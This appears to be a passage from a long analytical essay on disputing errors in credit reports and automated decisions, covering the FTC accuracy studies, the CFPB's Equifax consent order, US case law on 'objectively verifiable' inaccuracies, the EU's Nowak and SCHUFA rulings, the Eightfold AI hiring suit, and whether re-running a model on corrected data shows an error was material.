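People in the last row had probably faced higher interest rates than they should have, for instance on a car loan or a mortgage. Most corrections had smaller effects. According to the FTC, about one participant in 20 saw their score change by more than 25 points, and one in 250 by more than 100.

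The study treated an error as confirmed if the credit bureau changed the report, so its error rate partly depends on how well the dispute process worked. A credit bureau must delete an entry that it cannot verify, and some of those entries may have been accurate. In other cases, a furnisher may have confirmed a false entry. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2013) noted that the credit bureaus corrected all the disputed errors for 97 people and only some for 109. The remaining 56 people got no changes. These numbers don't show how many of the rejected disputes were justified.

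Turner, Varghese and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies on Measuring the Accuracy of U.S. Consumer Credit Reports*, argued that press coverage had made errors in credit reports look like a bigger problem than they were. The Policy & Economic Research Council (PERC) had run a study similar to the FTC's in 2011, with 2,338 people. Participants in PERC's study thought 19 percent of their reports contained an inaccuracy, compared with 24 percent in the FTC's. But corrections raised the score by 25 points or more in only about 1 percent of PERC's reports and 2 percent of the FTC's.

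The 2 percent is compatible with the FTC's one in 20 because the first is a share of reports and the second is a share of people, who each have three reports. Two percent of 2,968 reports is about 59, and one in 20 participants is about 50 people, so most of them had a large error at only one credit bureau. The 2 percent is more relevant to a lender that checks a single report, and the one in 20 is more relevant to someone who will apply for many things over the years at companies that use different credit bureaus.

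Turner and colleagues also report that only 3.9 percent of the people the FTC approached took part. The FTC matched its sample to the general public on demographics and credit scores, but people who suspected an error may still have been more willing to join. Even so, the results support the premise that wrong data are common enough to matter. The credit bureaus had files on about 210 million people in the mid-2000s, and 5 percent of that is more than 10 million.

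Neither study tested how well the dispute process works for someone acting alone. The FTC's participants had a trained helper to find errors, while many people never look at their reports. In a 2004 government survey cited by the FTC and Federal Reserve Board, only 58 percent of consumers had ever seen their credit report. Of those, 8 percent said a refusal or similar decision was the reason for ordering it.

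### What an investigation consists of

TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes over 38 million items in 2021, according to the news organisation ProPublica (2026). That is about 222,000 items per worker. If people had handled them all, they would have had roughly half a minute for each item, assuming a 2,000-hour working year. TransUnion told ProPublica that it has since added staff but would not say how many.

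Half a minute might be enough to compare a letter with an entry, but not to call a lender or deal with a contradiction. The credit bureaus rely heavily on automation. The most detailed account is the *Consent Order* (2025) that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, issued after examining Equifax's procedures. During the examination, Equifax was processing about 765,000 disputes a month. Equifax agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

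The CFPB described the exchange with furnishers as "almost entirely automated". People who filed online had to choose from a list of descriptions that covered less than a quarter of Equifax's internal codes. The furnisher could explain its answer only with a two-digit code. In the vast majority of disputes, Equifax accepted that answer without review, even if the consumer's documents contradicted it.

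Equifax could correct some entries based on the consumer's documents alone. But it generally required a document to show the person's name, address and full account number, and sometimes the furnisher's letterhead. It did not publish these criteria or tell people why their documents had not met them, and its agents never looked at most of the documents people submitted online. Equifax could have rejected Aisha's letter because it showed only the last four digits of her account number.

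Bankruptcy records are an even simpler case, because the courts keep them in a cheap public database. Equifax's policies did not call for its agents to check that database, even when someone sent evidence that Equifax's records vendor was wrong. In 2020, Equifax found that it had sent about 50,000 people letters describing their bankruptcies as "discharged" when the courts had dismissed them.

Even after a person won a dispute, the debt could return to their credit report. If a debt collector sold the debt to another firm, the new owner could report it again, and Equifax's matching rules might not recognise it. Equifax could also treat a person's later disputes as frivolous if they disputed the same entry more than twice in 90 days without new information, even though it had no good way to tell whether its own mistake had caused the repeat disputes.

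The CFPB fined Equifax $15 million, partly for "excessive deference to furnishers" and partly for other failures, including a 2022 coding error that produced wrong scores. More importantly, it required Equifax to change its procedures. Equifax must show people the entry they are disputing, give examples of the documents it accepts, and let them follow the dispute's progress. It must also check furnishers' answers for contradictions and track which furnishers produce many repeat disputes or illogical replies. It must have a way to identify furnishers whose investigations are persistently deficient and remove their data.

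None of this requires Equifax to stop automating. Software could flag cases where a lender wrote "paid in full" in a letter but reported in its coded reply that the customer still owes money. The more serious defect was that often neither a person nor a program compared the two.

### Relief rates and enforcement

A person who can't resolve a problem with a credit bureau can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint and gives the company up to 60 days to answer. The company reports whether it provided relief, which usually means changing the credit report. About 3.9 million of the 5.6 million complaints the CFPB received between January 2024 and June 2025 concerned the three credit bureaus, according to its *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025). Monthly volumes had risen by almost 3,000 percent since January 2020. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy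 group, puts the total for 2025 at 5 million in a 2026 issue brief.

These figures count complaints, not people, so someone who complains about the same debt at all three credit bureaus is counted three times. Many complaints may also be unfounded. The share that ends in relief is more informative, but it has changed far too much to measure accuracy alone.

The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2023) shows that the credit bureaus reported relief in nearly 25 percent of complaints in 2019 but less than 2 percent in 2021. By late 2020 they were closing most complaints within a few days, usually by saying that a third party had probably filed them or by referring them to the ordinary dispute process. The CFPB publicly criticized these practices in January 2022. That year, TransUnion reported relief in most complaints and Experian in nearly half. Equifax reported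 none, but its written replies suggested it was providing relief at a similar rate.

The pattern then reversed at Experian and TransUnion. ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20 percent of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and less than 1 percent in 2025. TransUnion's rate began falling in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax's rate did not fall similarly. ProPublica's percentages may not be comparable with the CFPB's earlier ones, which cover only people who said they had already tried to fix the problem with the company. The comparison among the three companies, however, comes from a single analysis.

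In February 2025, the CFPB's new acting director ordered the agency to stop nearly all its work. The agency later dropped several enforcement actions, including a lawsuit accusing TransUnion of deceptive practices. ProPublica found that the agency had approved another action against TransUnion in July 2024, similar to the one against Equifax, but never brought it. Equifax remained under specific legal obligations because it had signed a consent order in January 2025, days before the change of administration.

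The comparison is suggestive but involves only three companies. The order also does not specifically mention Equifax's handling of complaints from the CFPB, so any effect on them was probably indirect. Experian faced legal pressure too, as the CFPB had sued it in January 2025 over what the agency called "sham investigations", and in October a judge refused to dismiss the case. If enforcement explains the difference, a binding order with continuing supervision seems to have had more effect than a pending lawsuit.

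How often a company grants relief can also be a poor measure of whether it gets the facts right, because a credit bureau under pressure might delete accurate debts to keep its relief rate up. A better test would repeat the FTC's study and have someone independent check the disputed facts, instead of treating the bureaus' own corrections as confirmation.

### Credit-repair firms and bots

The credit bureaus say many complaints are illegitimate. Credit-repair firms charge people to challenge negative entries, and Experian says some mislead customers into thinking the firms can remove accurate information. In July 2025 Experian argued that the vast majority of recent complaints were of this kind and that it should not have to answer individual complaints from the CFPB. TransUnion attributed its lower relief rate to a new process that sends third-party complaints lacking enough documentation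 to a different internal channel.

The CFPB partly agrees. A spokesperson told ProPublica that bots and credit-repair firms had flooded the complaint system, and the agency's 2025 report mentions large language models and AI agents as a further strain. The law also gives people a reason to file in bulk, because a credit bureau must delete whatever it cannot verify in time. Someone with an accurate but damaging debt may get it removed if the furnisher is slow to reply. According to the consent order, Equifax sometimes missed its deadlines and deleted entries whether or not the furnisher had confirmed them.

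Mass filing is a real problem, but it probably does not explain most of Experian's decline. For new, invalid complaints alone to lower the relief rate from 20 percent to 1 percent, total complaints would have to grow about twentyfold. The CFPB's figures show that complaints about the credit bureaus grew roughly thirtyfold over five and a half years, so a twentyfold increase in a single year is very unlikely. Bulk filers also have little reason to spare Equifax, which did not report a similar decline. The CFPB's data show that Experian was closing more complaints with administrative responses instead of substantive ones. This could mean that it became much stricter about which complaints it considered, and some of those it set aside may well have been invalid.

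Credit bureaus filter out bulk complaints, but the CFPB and a House subcommittee both found that the filters were too broad and had dismissed legitimate complaints. According to one bureau's standard reply in the CFPB's 2023 report, a complaint looks like the work of a credit-repair firm if its wording resembles that of at least 20 others within 45 days. But similar wording is weak evidence of bad faith, because consumers can copy the FTC's sample letter for disputing errors.

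In 2026 the CFPB began warning people that a credit bureau might ignore their complaint if they had not gone to the bureau first. Requiring this sounds more reasonable, but the bureaus' records of earlier disputes look unreliable. About 90 percent of people who complain say they have already tried to fix the problem with the bureau. From 2024 to mid-2025, Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in about 37 percent of cases and TransUnion in about 30 percent, while Experian's figure was usually higher than the share of consumers who reported one.

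### Who has to prove the error

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act as written, a person disputing an entry does not have to prove it false, because the credit bureau must remove any entry it cannot verify. In the terms of the earlier sections, she needs only enough evidence to trigger a review, and the operator has to justify keeping the entry.

The right to dispute is weak when a furnisher can verify a debt by sending a two-digit code, because the company that may have made the mistake also decides whether it made one. In practice, the consumer then has to disprove the entry, often without seeing the furnisher's records.

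ProPublica reports that Colorado accountant Rebecca Sheppard's credit score fell by about 85 points because of a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. She disputed the debt twice with the three credit bureaus and then complained to the CFPB, but all three replied that they had verified it as hers. She then sent a letter from the loan's account manager stating that she was not responsible for it. TransUnion answered with a postcard saying it did not believe the request came from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026.

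Few people could present better evidence than Sheppard, and answering the question required no expertise. Her case is one side's account of an unresolved dispute, but it fits the failures that the CFPB found at Equifax. It also suggests that a person with a good case may have to go to court. But NCLC complains that judges have excused credit bureaus when an inaccuracy is not "objective and verifiable", a test that can exclude some disputes about what a person legally owes.

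Dispute investigations are weak largely because credit bureaus have little financial reason to do them properly without a regulator or a serious risk of lawsuits. The bureaus' customers are lenders and other businesses, and the people in the files cannot take their data elsewhere. At Equifax's volume, ten minutes of human attention for each dispute would require about 765 full-time workers. If each cost 50,000 dollars a year, an invented but modest figure, the total would be about 38 million dollars a year. That is more than twice the one-off penalty Equifax paid, although the changes required by the order may have cost it more.

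Moving the burden of proof does not solve this by itself. If the credit bureau has to defend every entry, bulk filers can get accurate debts removed, which makes the reports less useful to lenders. But people like Sheppard can lose despite having the right documents if consumers have to disprove every entry. One compromise would be to publish a list of documents that count as good evidence, such as a letter from the lender or a court record. If someone supplied one, the furnisher would have to answer it with its own records instead of a code. This would do little for a bot with no documents, as long as the credit bureau could detect forgeries.

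The Equifax order goes partly in this direction by requiring the company to give examples of acceptable documents and prohibiting it from adopting a furnisher's answer without evaluating it. Equifax has to comply for five years, so comparing its decisions before and after the order expires would be a fairly good test of whether it keeps the new procedures when a regulator no longer enforces them.

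## The line between a checkable fact and a judgment

The proposal assumes that reviewers can tell a checkable fact from a judgment they should leave alone. US courts have had to draw a similar line for credit reports. A consumer can sue over a careless investigation of a disputed entry only if the entry was inaccurate. Five federal appeals courts now add that an inaccuracy counts only if it is "objectively and readily verifiable". Under this test, consumers have lost disputes about fairly ordinary facts, such as whether a man knew his daughter was using his name to rent a flat.

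### How US courts arrived at the test

Some courts used to let consumers sue over factual disputes but not legal ones. The two are hard to separate, because a statement like "she owes $800" depends on both facts and law. A newer test, based on whether the disputed information is verifiable enough, began in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. In *Mader v. Experian* (2023), a man argued that his bankruptcy had cancelled a student loan that was still on his credit report. The law on that kind of loan was unresolved, so the court held that the debt's status was not verifiable enough for the report to count as inaccurate.

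Later that year, in *Sessa v. Trans Union*, the same court made clear that some legal questions can meet the test. A credit report listed a large final payment on a leased car as a debt. The customer said the lease only gave her an option to buy the car at that price. The trial judge had dismissed this as a legal dispute. The appeals court sent the case back for the judge to consider whether the error was objectively and readily verifiable. Verifying it may have required little more than reading the lease.

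The next case concerned two customers of a timeshare company who said they no longer owed it money. According to the ABA Banking Journal's *Eleventh Circuit affirms dismissal of FCRA lawsuit* (2024), the CFPB told the court in *Holden v. Holiday Inn Club Vacations* that the distinction between law and fact was ambiguous and potentially unworkable. The American Bankers Association, which publishes the journal, replied that making furnishers resolve legal disputes would also be unworkable. The court refused to limit claims to purely factual errors, but the customers still lost because it was not clear from their contracts whether they owed the money.

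A single complaint can contain both kinds of dispute. Shelby Roberts, a tenant in North Carolina, said that her former landlord had invented a $791 bill, partly for a new stove that it never bought, because she had insisted on her rights under the lease. Whenever she disputed the debt, the debt collector only asked the landlord to confirm it. The Fourth Circuit's *Shelby Roberts v. Carter-Young, Inc.* (2025) allows claims based on legal disputes if the error is objectively and readily verifiable. It excludes disputes, such as those over fraud or retaliation, that require complex fact-gathering, decisions about credibility or answers to unsettled questions of law. Under that test, the purchase of the stove is probably checkable, because the landlord should have a receipt, but the landlord's motive for billing her is not. The court left the trial judge to sort through her allegations.

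Mary Reyes disputed more than $2,500 in charges on her Citibank card as fraudulent. Citibank refused to cancel them because she still had the card and the purchases had used its chip, which Citibank said nobody could duplicate. She stopped paying, and Citibank reported the debt to Equifax. In *Reyes v. Equifax* (2025), the Fifth Circuit treated the entry as accurate because the account was hers, the charges were on it, and she had not paid them. Whether she legally owed the money was a matter between her and Citibank.

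Reyes also relied on the rule that a credit bureau must delete information it cannot verify. The Fifth Circuit answered that the alleged error must first be objectively verifiable. This requirement greatly weakens what looked like a strong statutory protection. If nobody can readily establish whether a debt is valid, the bureau can now keep the entry despite the dispute.

### The identity-theft verdict in *Ward*

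The Tenth Circuit case *Ward v. National Credit Systems, Inc.* (2026) concerned a flat in Texas that Robbin Ward's daughter rented in his name without paying all the rent. Her application included copies of his driver's licence and social security card, his Colorado address, and her own pay stubs altered to show his name. Ward told the debt collector that he was a victim of identity theft, and sent an official identity-theft report and evidence that he lived and worked in Colorado. The collector confirmed that the documents matched and kept reporting the debt. A jury found that it had negligently failed to investigate and awarded him $500,000 for emotional distress.

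In July 2026 the appeals court reversed the verdict. The collector would have had to take Ward's word that he was not involved. Even if his daughter had confessed and cleared him, the collector would have had to decide whether to believe her. If Ward had learned of the fraud later and covered for her, it was unclear whether he would legally owe the rent.

The evidence left some room for doubt. Ward had once lent his daughter his licence for other purposes, and he recognised the pay stubs as hers, but he maintained that an unknown thief had stolen both his details and hers. He says he realised what she had done only when he saw videos of her living in the flat.

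Judge Nina Wang, who presided over the trial, had upheld the verdict in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order on Post-Trial Motions*. She thought it was objectively verifiable whether Ward had filled out the application or his daughter had done so with his permission. She was clearly right in one sense, because the question has a true answer and a jury had heard the witnesses and implicitly decided it. The Tenth Circuit was asking the narrower question of whether the collector could establish the answer from the records readily available to it.

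Whether a fact is checkable therefore depends on who is checking. A complaints officer who sees only the file can check much less than a tribunal that can question witnesses and order a company to produce documents. If reviewers of AI decisions have only the file, the ground of wrong data will exclude many mistakes that have nothing to do with the system's reasoning.

| More likely to be checkable | Less likely to be checkable |
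|---|---|
| The loan has someone else's social security number | The thief was a relative who used the right number |
| The consumer has already paid the debt | The contract may no longer require payment |
| The landlord never bought the stove | The landlord sent the bill in retaliation |
| A borrower reported as behind was keeping to a bankruptcy plan | Unsettled law decides whether bankruptcy cancelled the loan |

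### Who loses when hard facts count as uncheckable

This distinction is hardest on people whose identity was stolen by someone they know. In *Paulino v. Western Funding* (2024), which the Tenth Circuit contrasted with Ward's case, someone had taken out a car loan in a man's name with the wrong address and social security number, and those mismatches were enough for his case to go ahead. A daughter or former partner is more likely to have the right details, which leaves the victim with a weaker claim. Tenants are also at a disadvantage if their main evidence against a landlord is their own account.

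Still, there are good reasons for the test. Debt collectors are not courts, and few people would want them to decide who is lying. If a bare allegation of fraud were enough to remove a debt, people could erase debts they owed. Consumers can also take the underlying dispute elsewhere. The Tenth Circuit suggested that Ward could have gone to the police or asked a court to declare that he owed nothing. Roberts sued her landlord in small claims court, and within weeks the landlord settled and had the debt removed. But she was selling her house at the time and couldn't find a new home with the debt on her report, and most people would probably hesitate to sue over $791.

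The Tenth Circuit accepts that a furnisher must investigate when a credit bureau passes on a dispute. Ward's lawyer, Matthew Osborne, therefore went too far when he told the TV station Denver7, in *Your credit report may be harder to fix*, that companies no longer have to investigate if they can say they can't verify the consumer's claim. The Fourth Circuit adds that a furnisher will sometimes have to investigate before it can tell whether the alleged error is verifiable. But a consumer whose dispute fails the test cannot win damages for a poor investigation. The law firm McGuireWoods, in *Tenth Circuit Joins Growing Consensus*, already advises furnishers to seek early dismissal of identity-theft claims that rest on the consumer's uncorroborated account.

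Rebecca Sheppard's credit report listed her ex-husband's student loan. She should be in a better position than Ward because she has the account manager's letter to support her account.

Courts can hear the disputes that credit bureaus and furnishers cannot resolve. The proposal for AI decisions would need something similar. Otherwise, a factual dispute too hard for the first reviewer would be closed in the same way as a dispute about the judgment, even though a better-equipped reviewer could settle it.

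### Opinions and the European right to correction

The General Data Protection Regulation gives people in the EU a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. The US cases concern facts that are hard to establish, but the EU's Court of Justice has also had to consider whether an assessment of a person can be corrected at all.

In *YS* (2014), decided under an earlier law, applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see the internal document in which an official had set out their details and analysed their cases. The court held that the details were personal data but the legal analysis was not, because only the details were something an applicant could check and have corrected. In the court's view, extending the right of access to the analysis would help people obtain government documents, not protect their privacy.

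The court took a broader view in *Nowak* (2017). Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, since the comments recorded an assessment of his performance and could affect him. But he could not use the right to correction to improve his answers, because the script was meant to show what he knew on the day, and his wrong answers showed that accurately.

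The court gave examples of real inaccuracies in an exam script: someone might have mixed up two candidates' papers or lost some of the pages, or the comments might not accurately record the examiner's evaluation. In the last case, the candidate can have the record of the examiner's judgment corrected, but not the judgment itself. If the model estimated Aisha's chance of repaying at 0.73 and the bank's file records 0.37, she has a claim. *Nowak* is little help to her if the file correctly records 0.73 and she thinks the estimate should be 0.90.

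*YS* and *Nowak* are therefore close to the proposal, but the proposal goes a little further because it would set the limits of the appeal itself. The two cases limit what people can achieve through data protection law and leave other areas of law to deal with bad decisions. An applicant refused a residence permit can still appeal, and an exam board may have its own appeals process.

### A right to reasonable inferences

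Wachter and Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that this leaves people with too little control over what companies conclude about them. They proposed a new right for "high-risk" inferences, which are those that invade privacy or damage a person's reputation, or that are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to justify three things:

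- why the underlying data are an acceptable basis for it
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision at hand
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

Afterwards, the person could challenge an unreasonable inference. The insurer in Bayamlıoğlu's example, which treats people who search for deep-fryers as health risks, would have to explain why it should be allowed to use search histories, why an interest in deep-fryers matters for insurance, and how often people who search for them become ill. A customer could then reply that she was buying one for a restaurant.

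The proposal has raised several concerns, some of which seem serious. A company may have to reveal trade secrets to justify its methods. "Acceptable" is a vague standard, so regulators and courts could disagree about the same practice. Companies may object that the law should regulate what they do to people, not what they believe about them. It is also debatable whether the proposal belongs in data protection law, since lending and employment have their own rules on fair decisions.

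The right is also limited because reliability is a property of a method across many people. Suppose that of every 100 applicants with an estimate of 0.73, 73 repay. The method is then well calibrated, and the bank could probably justify it, but Aisha still wouldn't know whether the correct estimate for her is 0.73 or 0.90. The right would protect her much better against a careless inference than against a careful one that happens to be wrong about her. Still, a company that had never tested its method could no longer defend the result simply by calling it an opinion.

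### When one system's conclusion is the next one's fact

In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks job applicants for large employers. Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. She applied for two jobs at PayPal through an Eightfold web page in December 2025 and did not get an interview.

Outten & Golden and Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* describes a chain of inferences. A language model first compares the applicant's history with the job. The software then calculates features such as skill overlap, the applicant's likely future job titles and "hireability", meaning the chance that the applicant would join a company like the one hiring. Finally, it combines these features into a match score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps.

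The complaint also quotes Eightfold's privacy policy, which lists inferences about an applicant's attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes among the personal data it uses. The law firm Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) mentions labels such as "team player" and "introvert". To an employer, either label looks like a fact about the applicant.

Kistler and Bhaumik argue that Eightfold's output is a consumer report, the legal category that includes credit reports. If so, applicants should get notice, a copy and a chance to dispute errors. Eightfold denies the allegations. In a July 2026 brief supporting its request that a federal court dismiss the case, it said that it is a software company and does not compile dossiers from third-party sources, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). On October 1, Mills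 still described the legal question as open in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026). CFPB guidance from 2024 supported the applicants' theory, but FindLaw reports that the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025.

The applicants' argument is consistent with the law's original purpose. The senator who introduced the Fair Credit Reporting Act, quoted in the complaint, was worried about files that recorded 45 million people's drinking, marital problems and reputations, largely from conversations with neighbours. The Act's definition of a consumer report accordingly includes information about character and personal characteristics. The law firm Fox Rothschild argues in *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) that the more a tool makes subjective assessments instead of organising facts, the stronger the case that its output is a consumer report.

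Inferences make the Act more likely to apply, but they will also be the hardest entries to dispute. If Kistler wins and finds that the software recorded the wrong degree, she can send her diploma, but if it called her an introvert, no document would show that she isn't one. Under the test in *Ward*, she would probably have no claim over the label. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, words its test differently, requiring information to be "patently incorrect" or materially misleading, but "introvert" would be difficult to challenge there too. Seeing the label would still help her, because she could tell the employer it was wrong or look for a factual error behind it.

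The problem gets worse when an inference moves between companies. Suppose a data broker's model labels Aisha's employment "unstable" and sells the label to her bank. If she complains, the bank can truthfully say that its file matches what the broker sent. The reasoning in *Reyes* is similar, since Equifax accurately reported what Citibank believed the plaintiff owed. But the bank's model uses the label as information about Aisha, not about the broker's opinion, so the relevant question is whether it is true of her.

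Errors also accumulate. If a decision uses three inferred labels, each right for 80 percent of people, and their errors are independent, all three are right for only 51 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A reviewer who accepts every label as a fact will therefore often start from a false description of the person. The share of wrong decisions can be lower than the share of people with a wrong label, because a label with little weight may not change the outcome.

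The Court of Justice dealt with part of this problem in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The rights that come with automated decisions can then apply to the company that produced the score as well as to the lender. The ruling helps people identify which company to complain to, but they still need grounds to challenge the score.

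### Facts that an AI reads or supplies

Many systems now use language models to read documents, so even a plain fact in the file may have been recorded by a model. If a model reads Aisha's payslip and records her monthly income as $5,000 instead of $6,000, the data is wrong, and comparing the entry with the payslip will prove it.

A fact is harder to check when the model supplies it. If Aisha's application names her employer but not its industry, a model might add "hospitality" from its training, and the file would contain no document to compare it with. Leaving the field blank would be much less dangerous, because an employee could see that the industry is missing and look it up.

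How often a model gives a wrong answer instead of leaving a blank can therefore matter as much as how many answers it gets right. In an invented example, two models each have to supply 1,000 facts from memory, and each gets 900 right. The first gives wrong answers for 60 of the rest and leaves 40 blank, while the second gives 5 wrong answers and leaves 95 blank. The first puts twelve times as many false entries into people's files.

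Some facts that a model supplies may never be recorded in the file. A model that reads a whole application and returns only a score might treat a two-year gap in someone's work history as a prison sentence, when she was caring for a parent. She can't dispute that assumption because there is no record of it. An operator could reduce the problem by having one system extract the facts, each with its source, and allowing the scoring system to use only that list. Entries without a source would then be easy to spot, and the operator could remove them unless someone confirmed them. But the scoring system would lose any useful information the list left out.

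### Grading five statements

There is no clean boundary between facts and judgments, so it is probably better to grade statements by what it would take to settle them. A reviewer can first look for a record outside the system that settles the point. If there isn't one, the reviewer can consider whether someone with the power to hear witnesses could settle it, and whether the statement has a definition that two people would apply the same way. A statement that fails all three tests is a judgment for the purposes of the proposal.

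| Statement in Aisha's file | What would settle it | What a reviewer could do |
|---|---|---|
| "Born on 4 May 1991" | A birth certificate | Correct the entry from the document |
| "Pays 600 dollars a month on a car loan" | The car lender's payment records | Correct it unless the lender's records contradict her |
| "Owes rent on a flat in Texas" | Possibly witnesses and a ruling on the law | Mark it as disputed and refer it to a body that can hear both sides |
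| "Unstable employment" | A definition, if there is one | Apply the definition, or treat the label as a judgment |
| "Unlikely to repay" | Nothing available when the bank decides | Check the facts behind it, but not the conclusion |

The grade depends on the circumstances as well as the wording. A date of birth is usually easy to check, but a refugee without papers may have one that an official estimated. The car loan would move down a row if Aisha said a relative had taken it out in her name.

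The proposal needs the most care with the unpaid rent. A reviewer can't settle that dispute from the file alone, but settling it doesn't require understanding a superhuman model. Barring challenges to the entry would spare the operator an expensive inquiry without protecting the quality of the system's judgment. Someone also has to decide whether the bank may use the entry while the dispute is open. A rule that the bank must ignore every disputed debt would encourage false disputes, but if the bank could use them all, the delay would harm people like Ward. A bank could reasonably give more weight to a debt that a court has confirmed after hearing both sides than to one that only a collector has verified.

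Whether Aisha can check the label "unstable employment" depends largely on how the operator defines it. If the broker defines it as more than three jobs in two years, she can show that she had only two. If the label comes from a model and has no definition, the bank should not be able to use it as data in its decision and then dismiss her complaint by calling it an opinion. Treating it as a judgment would at least require the bank to show her the facts behind it, so that she could check those instead.

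"Unlikely to repay" combines a forecast with a choice of words. The model estimated a 0.73 probability that Aisha would repay, which made repayment more likely than not. The bank labels her unlikely to repay only because its threshold is 0.80. She can check whether the bank applied that threshold, and she can correct the debt and income figures behind the estimate. Under the proposal, she cannot contest whether 0.73 was the right estimate for someone with her true record.

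## Whether correcting the data changes the decision

When Aisha's car lender confirms that she has paid off her loan, the bank corrects its file. But its refusal still stands, so she has no mortgage. Whether the refusal should change too depends on how much the error affected the model's estimate, and usually only the bank or its vendor can find that out.

### Material errors and the re-run

Re-running the model on the corrected data shows whether an error was material, meaning that it changed the decision. The bank refuses Aisha if her estimated risk of default is above 20 percent, and her estimate was 27 percent. If removing the car loan lowers it to 18 percent, the error was material and the bank should reverse the refusal. If the error was instead a phone bill wrongly marked as late, and correcting it lowers the estimate only to 24 percent, the record was still wrong, but the error was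 not material because the bank would have refused her anyway.

Errors can be material together even when none is material alone. If correcting the phone bill takes Aisha from 27 to 24 percent, and correcting an out-of-date salary takes her from 27 to 22, then both corrections would take her to 19, assuming their effects add up. A bank that tested each dispute separately would uphold the refusal twice. In many models the effects don't simply add up, so the only reliable method is to correct every error and run the whole record again. That includes errors in her favour, such as a savings account the bank counted twice, so someone whose file has errors in both directions might reasonably hesitate to ask for a full check.

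Most corrections probably don't change a decision. In the Federal Trade Commission's study of credit reports, roughly three-quarters of the people with corrections did not move to a better risk tier, so a lender that decided by tier would have made the same decision. Even when a correction doesn't reverse a refusal, it may lower the interest rate on another loan or help with a later application.

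### What a changed answer proves

Freiesleben and colleagues state the logic of the re-run as a theorem. In the notation introduced earlier, $\tilde{x}$ is the recorded data, $x$ is the true data, $\hat{d}$ is the decision the model gives, and $d$ is the decision that the true facts warrant. Assume that the model's decisions are correct for the data it receives, so that $\hat{d} = d$. If Aisha can prove that her true data are $x$ and not $\tilde{x}$, and if $\hat{d}(x) \neq \hat{d}(\tilde{x})$, then the original decision was wrong given the facts. The proof takes one line:

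$$d(x) = \hat{d}(x) \neq \hat{d}(\tilde{x})$$

The equals sign is the assumption that the model is correct, and the unequal sign is the result of the re-run.

The assumption is strong, but Freiesleben and colleagues defend it by pointing out that a bank that denied it would be questioning the model it relies on. This is a good argument in a dispute with the bank, which can hardly use the model to refuse Aisha and then reject it when it approves her. But the argument is about consistency and gives no evidence that 18 percent is the right estimate.

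The proof actually needs slightly less than the theorem assumes. The model has to be right only about people with Aisha's true data, and it may be wrong about everyone else. Unfortunately, the reverse is also possible: a model with an excellent overall record may be wrong about people like her. There are then four possible results:

| | The re-run changes the refusal | The re-run repeats the refusal |
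|---|---|---|
| The model is right about her true data | The refusal was wrong, and the re-run fixes it | The refusal was right despite the error in the file |
| The model is wrong about her true data | The refusal was right by luck, and the re-run replaces it with a mistake | The refusal was wrong, and the re-run repeats the mistake |

The bottom right-hand case is the most worrying for the proposal. If Aisha's true risk is 15 percent but the model estimates 24 percent even with correct data, the bank will tell her that it fixed her file, checked again and got the same answer. This sounds like confirmation even though both estimates come from the same faulty model. Re-running the model on corrected data measures the effect of the data error but can't detect an error in the model's judgment.

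### Why people cannot tell which errors matter

Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, objected to his sentence because the judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Its developer, Northpointe, kept secret how the program weighed each factor. Loomis had a constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information, and he argued that he couldn't verify the score without knowing how the program calculated it.

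In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of the score, partly because Loomis could check the information behind it. The court reasoned that he had seen the same report as the judge and could verify the answers to its 21 listed questions, which covered matters such as his criminal history, including 12 arrests and four new charges or arrests while on probation.

The court relied on something close to the proposal's distinction between inputs and judgment. But if Loomis had found that he had 11 arrests and not 12, he could have proved the mistake but not that it affected his score. In an earlier Wisconsin case, a court had held that defendants must see the background report that a judge reads before sentencing, since significant inaccuracies in it would probably affect the sentence. If such a report describes a crime wrongly, the judge can read the corrected version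 and decide what difference it makes, but when a score is calculated with a secret formula, the judge can estimate the effect of a wrong answer no better than the defendant can.

Loomis also had protections that the proposal would not give him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court said he could challenge the score by arguing that other information showed it was inaccurate, which amounts to disputing the judgment. It also held that judges could not use a score to decide how severe a sentence should be, or as the determining factor in whether someone could safely stay in the community. Judges must receive written warnings about COMPAS, including one about the secret weights. A warning may make a judge more cautious, but a judge can't use it to work out how far to adjust a score when one of the answers is wrong.

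Because the judge had discretion, a data error could matter to Loomis only if it changed his score and the correct score would have led to a different sentence. Re-running the tool with corrected data could show only whether the score changed. In Louisiana, by contrast, a risk score alone can bar a prisoner from parole. ProPublica (2025) describes Calvin Alexander, who had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and kept a clean disciplinary record before his parole hearing, but none of this could outweigh a score that was too high. A re-run would be far more informative under a rule like Louisiana's, because it would show whether the correction made the prisoner eligible for parole.

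According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, because of a high COMPAS score, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. He found that one of the answers in his assessment was wrong, but he couldn't show that it had raised his score because he didn't know how much weight the program gave it.

Rodríguez had done everything the proposal asks of a challenger. He had seen his record, identified a mistake and raised it with the people deciding. If he had also been required to prove that the mistake was material, he would have needed evidence that only the developer could produce. It would be more reasonable for him to prove only the error and for the operator to have to run the assessment again. If the operator couldn't or wouldn't, the reviewer could presume that the error was material.

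### Scores that nobody can correct one at a time

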